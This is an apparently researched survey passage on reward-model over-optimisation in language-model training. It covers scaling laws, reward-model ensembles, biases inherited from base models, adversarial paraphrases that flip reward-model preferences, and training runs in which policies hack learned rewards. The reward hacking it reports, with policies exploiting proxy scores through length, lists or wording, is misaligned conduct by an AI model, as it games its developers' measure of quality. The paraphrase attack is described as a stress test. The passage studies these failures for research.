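In the best-of-n example, the gold score peaks at about 147 answers per prompt and would fall back to its starting value only at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its peak is also very sensitive to $\beta$. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the gold score there from 0.90 to 1.07. A slightly better reward model therefore allows much more training, but a small error in the fitted $\beta$ also causes a large error in the estimated stopping point.

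The gain in average score is linear in $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, when the scores of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is $\sigma$ and the KL penalty has weight $\lambda$, then at the optimum from the previous section the average score has risen by $\sigma^2/\lambda$ and the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$. Eliminating $\lambda$ gives a gain of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma d$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact gain for any distribution, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. These formulas apply to the reward that training maximises, and the proxy scores in the 2022 experiments did rise roughly in a straight line. The gold score starts to rise in a similar way and then bends down.

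Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as much longer ones. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the average gold score would rise half a point for each one-point rise in proxy score, and would never fall.

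KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, since reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found the same in tests on summaries and on safe replies, where best-of-n came close to the highest reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO and GRPO fell well short. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak.

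### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxy reward models did better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size and $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew, so the true reward peaked later and at a higher value.

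More data also helped, but less predictably, and the team found no clean formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 on new pairs. Repeating the same data made little difference. The loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

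The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what retraining the reward model would achieve. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

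In the example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gold score at $d = 4.5$ from 0.90 to 1.52. Each further doubling, to four rounds and then eight, would raise it by the same amount. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

Policy size matters most for this topic because it is the only property of the trained model that Gao and colleagues varied. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and later against a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. Gao and colleagues call this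 "very preliminary evidence" in their summary.

The result is compatible with the theory that the effect of a learned reward depends on the starting policy. In the previous section, models A and B differed because B wrote exploits a hundred times as often. The two GPT-3 policies had learned from the same human demonstrations, so they may well have made the mistakes that the proxy rewards about equally often. A policy with different pretraining data or a different training method might make them more or less often.

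Other teams have reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score with open models, so over-optimisation is not specific to GPT-3. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used Pythia models for the policies and proxies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues used OPT models for the policy, the proxy and the gold model in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024). A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

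### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, exploiting several at once should be harder than exploiting one. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose the five proxies score a sound answer at 0.7, 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. They score an exploit that works on only the first proxy at 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The exploit has the higher average, 0.8 compared with 0.7. The sound answer ranks higher if the proxies are combined by taking the lowest score (0.6 compared with 0.1) or by subtracting half the variance from the average (0.70 compared with 0.19).

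In these experiments, the team deliberately flipped 25% of the gold model's labels, since human annotators disagree about that often. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 answers, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalising the variance between their scores removed over-optimisation entirely, while averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation on the noisy labels. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Under PPO, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

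These are good results, but all five proxies started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much that matters. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, with the same architecture and text corpus but different random seeds. The seed also determined which part of the corpus each model was trained on. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size. They trained these reward models on existing datasets, including human preferences between answers, and used a larger T5 reward model only as the evaluator.

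The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. For the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their differences appeared under optimisation. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, models with the same pretraining gave its picks much higher scores than models with different pretraining did. Two reward models with different pretraining chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Since the architecture and fine-tuning data were identical, the pretraining run alone must have shaped which mistakes a reward model made.

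Ensembles with varied pretraining accordingly did better than those with shared pretraining. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, the chosen summaries beat summaries from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five whose pretraining varied. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score fell most often with single reward models. With ensembles whose pretraining varied, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size.

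Some exploits earned high scores from every member of the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors but makes a summary less useful. The team thinks this happened because ensemble members disagree about close calls but not about answers far from their training data, where they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

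Each reward model's error on an answer can be written as $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all the models and $e_i$ is specific to one. Averaging $n$ reward models divides the variance of the $e_i$ part by $n$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a corresponding result for the trained policy. As the ensemble grows, the true reward at the optimum approaches what training on the members' common average would give, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If that common average is correct, the result matches training on the true reward, but otherwise even an infinitely large ensemble keeps the shared bias. The cautious rules don't help either, because when all the reward models overrate an answer by a similar amount, their scores have a high minimum and a low variance.

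### The 2026 revision of the scaling laws

Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing formula for data size. Their upper limit from the previous section grows roughly like $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$ for $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. They prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this limit.

In the 2022 formulas, the KL divergence at which training should stop depends on coefficients that a developer has to fit for each reward model. In the new theory it depends on the data. $K$ should be about $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that suit a given prompt, so ten times as many comparisons justify a KL divergence only 2.3 higher. The new formula gives the best achievable score but doesn't describe how fast the gold score falls if training continues.

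Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold model and built proxies on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$.

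A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and for this proxy the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better. The square root fitted clearly better only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. The data therefore firmly support very slow growth, but are weaker evidence for its exact form. The team selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool of 8,192 per prompt, all written by one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They didn't train a policy, so nothing in the test resembles a long training run.

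### The gold model makes mistakes too

The gold model can score millions of answers by one fixed standard, so researchers can locate the peak far more precisely than with human labels. But the gold model is itself a learned reward. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes. The gold model gave it 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, so the experiment counts the pothole answer as an improvement.

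Errors that the proxy shares with the gold model make over-optimisation look milder than it is, because a policy that exploits them raises both scores. The later conference version of the paper by Gao and colleagues warns that the method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that the underestimate probably worsens as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Eisenstein and colleagues saw signs of this when they added a second evaluator, a PaLM 2 model that had not learned from the same preference data. It detected more reward hacking than the large T5 evaluator did. A gold model from another family, like the one Aouad and colleagues used, should reduce the problem, though it may still share some errors with the proxy. Measuring real task success, as in some of the training runs discussed later, avoids the problem.

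The other weakness is that none of these experiments kept the proxy and the task fixed while changing the policy's model family. They are strong evidence that optimising a learned reward for long enough usually does damage, but they don't show whether a given reward model would damage a Llama policy sooner than a Qwen one. Razin and colleagues came closer to testing this when they found that the best reward model differed between Pythia and Llama policies, but they were studying how fast policies learn. A direct test would optimise policies from several families against one proxy and compare where their gold scores peak.

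## Comparisons of reward models built on different base models

In the ensemble experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, a different pretraining run was enough to change which mistakes a reward model made. Most developers build their reward models on a released model, often a Llama, Gemma or Qwen model, instead of pretraining one for the purpose. Several teams have compared reward models built on different families and found that the base model had some effect on the scores.

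### Preferences among single words

One-word answers are few enough that a reward model can score all of them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten high-ranking open reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

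One developer had trained two of the ten models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE". The Llama-based model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", with "LOVE" only 0.11 lower. Even a gap that small can matter in training, because with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ it multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by about 3, according to the closed form from the theory section.

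The team then measured how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens. Sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance in similarity, but this may partly reflect other factors, since closeness in size, a shared developer and closeness in rank on RewardBench (a public leaderboard) also predicted similarity. In the best-fitting regression, leaderboard rank had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. However, rank and base model overlap heavily: the three largest Gemma-based models ranked 2, 3 and 5, while the six Llama-based ones ranked between 10 and 20. Ten reward models are too few to separate the two effects.

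Most of the same team ran a better-controlled follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored 263 words instead of the whole vocabulary, taken from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad human values, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion covers relationships (love, family, friendship).

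On the positive questions, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as expected if the scores reflect what the words mean. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

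The difference between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models is real but moderate. In a search of the tokens that both families share, the 10 top-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, so they had more agency words than the Gemma-based models but still fewer agency words than communion words.

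A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference kept the same direction when the question was about the worst thing, so it may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly, whatever the question.

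### Where the gap comes from

To trace the gap, Christian and colleagues put the same questions to the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded the log-probability of each of 82 nouns, all single tokens in both vocabularies. The agency nouns ranked higher in Llama and the communion nouns ranked higher in Gemma, again with a reversal on the negative questions. The pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it existed before either model had seen any preference data. The test can't show which part of pretraining is responsible, since the two families differ in training text, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens).

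The team also treated the difference between the two models as a reward. As in the theory section, taking logarithms of the optimal policy gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a constant. Any two models can serve as the starting model $\pi_0$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If Gemma is $\pi_0$ and Llama is $\pi^*$, the log ratio of their probabilities is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

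In practice, the raw ratio is dominated by junk. A token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ in Gemma and $10^{-8}$ in Llama has a log ratio of 9.2, although neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the ratio by the token's average probability in the two models, $p$ in the first and $q$ in the second:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005, while a token whose probability rises from 10% to 60% scores 0.63. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with size.

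To test whether preference training erases such habits, the team trained its own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed where it was. In runs on subsets of a second dataset, from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank with more data and had mostly gone by about 100,000 pairs.

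Two further comparisons suggest that number is optimistic. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the other two did not close after 100,000 pairs. Another team trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained between them. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may preserve its biases too. The "love" and "freedom" pair of models from the 2025 study used the same method, so it is probably an extreme example.

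The new reward models were also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Updating every weight instead might remove the gap with less data, or remove more of it.

The question of what the greatest thing is has no correct answer, so none of these gaps is an error in itself. Christian and colleagues expect the highest-scoring words to influence a policy trained on such a reward model, which is likely, but they did not train such a policy.

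### Accuracy and familiar text

The base model also affects scores on questions that do have better and worse answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the RewardBench leaderboard, with 1,865 prompts in six areas. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing gets 25%. The team also trained 120 reward models, including the following, which were trained on the same mixture of preference data.

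| Base model | Average score | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Base | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 57.9 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Base | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 |

Each row shows the best of several runs, so differences of a point or so mean little. The Qwen-based reward models were clearly better at mathematics, and the one built on Qwen Instruct beat a reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which scored 69.9. The Qwen Instruct reward model did worst on safety.

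The first three rows are the most useful for separating the effects of pretraining and later tuning, because their base models share an architecture and a pretraining run. Tulu 3 8B SFT is the Allen Institute for AI's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B Base, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is Meta's. The averages of the reward models built on these three still differ by up to 8 points, so a reward model's abilities evidently depend on its base model's later tuning as well as on pretraining.

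Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text by their own base model. They had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the same answers, since high scores alone could mean that the base model's answers were better. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did, and those two groups likewise favoured their own base models. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data.

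Evidence is mixed on whether language models that act as judges, without a separate scoring layer, favour their own text or text from related models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable preference for a model's own text. It also cites an experiment with four open model families in which judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Such a preference needn't distort training, since GRPO cancels any bonus that is the same for everything a policy writes. The bonus matters if it is larger for the policy's most typical answers, because training would then favour those answers over better but less typical ones.

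### Preferences that flip under rewording

A reward model can also rank two answers differently after a change in wording that preserves the meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines a flip as a case where the reward model scores the better of two answers higher, but scores it lower than the other after an edit that should not affect a person's choice.

The study searches for paraphrases that flip the preference between two answers. It first calculates how strongly each token affects the gap between their scores and selects the five most influential positions in each answer. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those positions without changing the meaning. These steps repeat up to 15 times, stopping as soon as the preference flips. A simpler attack adds a warning to the better answer, such as "This response may be harmful or misleading", and an endorsement to the worse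 one.

The table gives results on 2,312 pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The flip rates cover only the pairs that each reward model ranked correctly at first.

| Reward model | Correct at first | Flipped by paraphrase | Flipped by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
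| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy thus falls from 61.9% to about 37% after the search. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, paraphrases flipped 63.1%, 64.1%, 60.0% and 27.7% of the initially correct pairs, in the order of the table. But the first three models initially ranked fewer than 30% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so their flip rates describe small and unusual subsets.

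The two Skywork models offer the closest comparison of base models here because they come from one developer's series. Their paraphrase rates on the harmlessness data differ by only 3 points, which could be chance. Their rates differ more from those of Beaver, which its developers trained for safety, and Poisoned-Reward, whose training data included deliberately corrupted examples, but those models differ in base, data and objective all at once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that flips are common across reward models, but weak evidence that the base model determines how common they are.

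High benchmark accuracy didn't prevent flips either. In the same study, the Llama-based Skywork model flipped more often than Poisoned-Reward, even though it scored 87.0% on RewardBench 2 and Poisoned-Reward scored 41.8%. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark covering 24 reward-model configurations, accordingly measures consistency across paraphrases separately from accuracy.

The search looks for the most damaging wording, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip a preference. The result is still relevant to training, because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring wording. But reinforcement learning uses only the scores of the policy's own samples and can't calculate which token to change, so it would probably find such wordings more slowly. The added sentences are a less convincing test of meaning-preserving edits, since a person might reasonably take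 a warning into account.

### From benchmark scores to trained policies

Malik and colleagues also found that their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is for best-of-16 sampling. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average results of the answers they selected.

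Training gave a different picture. The team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, which compares each score with a learned estimate of the expected reward where GRPO uses the group's mean. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the 17 runs by the reward model's base and preference data. (The last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so they shouldn't be compared with each other.)

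| Reward model | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data including Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base, data including Tulu's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, deliberately poor reward models | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

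The reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced a policy that scored 54.5, while a Tulu-based reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 produced one that scored 60.2.

The preference data doesn't explain this contrast. With Tulu's data and the same training settings, two Tulu-based reward models led to scores of 59.5 and 60.3, and a Llama-based one to 56.4. With Skywork's data added, a Tulu-based reward model led to 60.4, and two Llama-based ones to 54.5 and 55.8. Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy.

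Tulu and Llama Instruct share an architecture and a pretraining run, so their lineages differ only in later tuning. The team tested only reward models with the same tokenizer as the policy, which ruled out other families such as Qwen and Gemma. The experiment also used only one policy, so it can't show whether the Llama-based reward models would have been better for training Llama Instruct, as the lineage explanation predicts.

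The cause of the effect is still unknown. One possibility is low reward variance over the policy's answers, which Razin and colleagues link to slow learning. Another is that the scores are poorly scaled relative to the KL penalty, since scores that lie close together act like a stronger penalty. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran the mismatched reward models with a penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, but that is a fairly small change.

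The reported scores for all three Llama-based runs were slightly above the starting score, which is evidence of a weak benefit rather than damage. However, these scores come from the best checkpoint in each run, so a policy that improved early and then got worse would look much the same in the table.

In a later experiment, *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 87.9 and 88.5 on a version of RewardBench 2 that uses pairs of answers, and were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The team used each to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

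Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons behind the verdicts. When Qwen3-14B picked the right answer on RewardBench 2, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 20.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for RRM-32B. For example, a reward model might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply but cite its bullet points as the reason, and a policy could then learn to write bullet points. This explanation is sensible, but comparing two reward models can't establish it. The more successful one also belonged to the same model family as the policy, which may have contributed to the difference.

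Benchmarks of this kind are limited because they count every wrong ranking equally, whatever policy the reward model will train. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error's effect depends on that policy. An overrated answer usually does little harm if its score is still below the policy's average, because training won't reinforce it. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes also has little effect in a short enough run, although such an answer can still dominate the optimum, as the theory section showed. An undeservedly low score can even help if it stops training from settling on a mediocre answer that the policy often writes.

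Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build versions of ranking accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to a particular policy. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen policies, the new measures usually predicted the results of training better than unweighted accuracy, but their correlation with those results was sometimes still weak.

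## Training runs that use a learned reward alone

A learned reward's benchmark score only loosely predicts the results of training on it, so the direct test is to train a policy on the learned reward and track the true reward separately. Researchers mostly do this with mathematics problems and games, where a program can measure success without adding that measurement to the reward.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained three policies with the same method. With one version of their learned reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% accuracy on GSM8K, while Qwen3-4B reached 89.6%. Both reached about 90% with an outcome reward.

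### Learning a reward from worked solutions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. Here the examples are expert solutions, one per problem. People wrote the solutions for GSM8K, and language models wrote those for MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions).

The reward model, or critic, gives each token of a solution a probability $D$ of belonging to a good solution. It learns from two groups of examples. The good group holds the expert solutions and any of the policy's own solutions that end in the expert's answer. The bad group holds the policy's solutions that end in a different answer, plus expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. A formula then turns each probability into a token reward:

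$$v(y_t) = \log D(y_t) - \log\big(1 - D(y_t)\big)$$

A token with $D = 0.9$ earns +2.2, one with $D = 0.5$ earns 0, and one with $D = 0.1$ earns −2.2.

The critic first trains by itself for 250 steps. For the next 400 steps, the critic and the policy take turns. The policy writes eight answers to each problem, the critic makes three updates, and the policy makes one GRPO update on the critic's new scores. The critic's examples include the policy's recent answers, so in principle it can learn to give a new exploit lower scores soon after the policy starts using it. But the critic's updates also keep changing the reward that the policy is trained on.

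Fanconi and colleagues tested three versions of the reward. The sparse reward uses the critic's score for the last token only, the interval reward uses the scores for every 15th token, and the dense reward uses the scores for all tokens. Each version averages its scores over the answer, and GRPO turns that average into a single advantage for the whole answer. The dense reward therefore includes more of the critic's scores in the average, but the policy still gets no signal about which step went wrong.

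### Results for three policies

The table gives accuracy on test questions. Imitation means ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions.

| Training signal | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 89.0% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 53.5% | 48.4% | 57.1% |
| Sparse learned reward | 85.8% | 80.6% | 90.4% | 48.5% | 43.3% | 55.6% |
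| Interval learned reward | 78.8% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 50.6% | 36.6% | 53.5% |
| Dense learned reward | 38.4% | 64.6% | 89.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Imitation | 70.1% | 66.6% | 76.6% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 53.9% |

With the dense reward on GSM8K, Qwen3-4B finished 2 points below its result with the outcome reward, Llama3.1-8B 19 points below and Qwen2.5-7B 51 points below. The sparse reward came within about 3 points of the outcome reward for all three.

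The models ranked differently on the other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, Llama had the most trouble, and all three learned rewards left it worse than imitation did. On MedReason, the dense reward finished only 2 to 6 points below the outcome reward. Calling Qwen2.5-7B fragile would therefore be wrong, or at least too simple. The outcome reward had the highest accuracy in all nine model-task combinations, though some of its leads are small enough to be due to chance.

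The comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show directly whether the dense reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy or just failed to raise it. The reward much more likely lowered it, since simple imitation of the same solutions gave 70.1%.

The margins of error, about 1.5 to 2 points, come from resampling the test questions. They don't include the variation from repeating the training with another random seed, and adversarial training is often unstable. In a side experiment, the team varied the limit on the critic's scores for Llama3.2-3B, and accuracy moved between 52% and 58% with no clear pattern, which may indicate how large this variation is. Noise of that size probably wouldn't explain a gap of 51 points, but the 38.4% could still be from an unusually bad run.

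### Why the dense reward was less stable

Fanconi and colleagues blame the token-level training, which they argue amplifies the critic's misclassifications and so makes the policy's reward noisier. They also warn more generally that in the dense version the policy can settle on a narrow range of answers, and that the reward keeps changing as the critic learns.

The first point is plausible because of how the critic's training data is labeled. Each solution has one label, good or bad, and the dense version applies it to every token. A wrong solution to the fraction problem may open with a correct line such as "let the numerator be $x$", which is then labeled bad there but good in correct solutions. At early tokens, the critic has little except style to base its score on, whereas at the last token it has the whole solution as context.

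Suppose a wrong solution has 100 tokens. The critic gives a probability of 0.9 to the first 90, which are fluent and mostly correct, and 0.1 to the last 10. The dense reward is 1.76, while the sparse reward, which uses only the last token, is −2.2. A plainer, correct solution with a probability of 0.8 throughout scores 1.39 under both rewards, so it beats the wrong solution only under the sparse reward.

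Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the dense critic for Qwen2.5-7B still contained useful information after the policy had gone wrong. When it chose the best of 16 GSM8K answers from that policy, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 55.7%. It scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71.4% of the time, about the same as the sparse critic's 69.9%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because each critic judged its own policy's answers. A critic can evidently rank most pairs of answers correctly and still make the policy worse, as the earlier comparisons of reward models also suggested.

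### Outcome information in the critic's labels

R-AIRL, which Fanconi and colleagues present as needing no verifier, sorts the policy's solutions by comparing their final answers with the expert's. A rule-based verifier does essentially the same thing on GSM8K, so R-AIRL does use an outcome signal. The signal is weak because it reaches the policy only through the critic, does not measure the reasoning, and is wrong whenever the expert is wrong.

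The team tested the importance of answer agreement by training Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with the interval reward. The policy reached 56% accuracy with answer agreement and 31% without it. Without answer agreement, every expert solution counted as good and every policy solution as bad, so a critic can separate the two groups by writing style without evaluating the mathematics. Accordingly, the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness was only 0.18, compared with 0.47 when answer agreement was used.

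Adding the deliberately corrupted solutions raised the critic's rate of scoring correct answers above wrong ones from 77% to as much as 85%, but the policy's accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%. Nearly all the benefit to the policy came from comparing answers. I would therefore count this experiment as evidence for outcome information, even though the reward formula contains none.

The choice of checkpoint also used outcome information. The team measured accuracy on validation problems during each run and tested the checkpoint that scored best. The test results therefore omit any damage that came later, and a developer without known answers couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. The 38.4% is also a worse result than it appears, because it came from the best checkpoint of its run.

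### The same reward models with three Qwen policies

R-AIRL builds each critic on the same base model as its policy, so changing the policy also changes the reward. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison by training the same three policies with each of two fixed process reward models, using three random seeds per setting.

Both reward models started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and learned from the step-by-step solutions that Lightman and colleagues had collected, but only the supervised one used the human labels. To train the unsupervised one, the team put about 13 solutions into one prompt, with a plus after each step before a proposed first error and a minus at the error. The language model's probabilities for those marks measured how plausible the proposals were together, and the reward model learned to propose error positions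 that scored well.

The supervised and unsupervised reward models were equally good at judging finished answers. When each picked the best of eight solutions, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 60.0% with the supervised model and 60.1% with the unsupervised one. When they were used for training, however, the results differed from the start.

| Policy | Supervised reward model alone | Unsupervised reward model alone | Average accuracy, outcome reward | Average accuracy, unsupervised reward model |
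|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacking from about iteration 30 | Hacking from about iteration 100 | 47.7% | 48.6% (before hacking) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacking within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacking after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations | 43.2% | 47.3% |

Whether a policy exploits a reward model depends on both the policy and the reward model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was among the first policies to exploit the supervised reward model, but it never exploited the unsupervised one. It has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-7B and differs mainly in its further training on mathematical text, so architecture can't explain why only Qwen2.5-7B exploited the unsupervised reward model.

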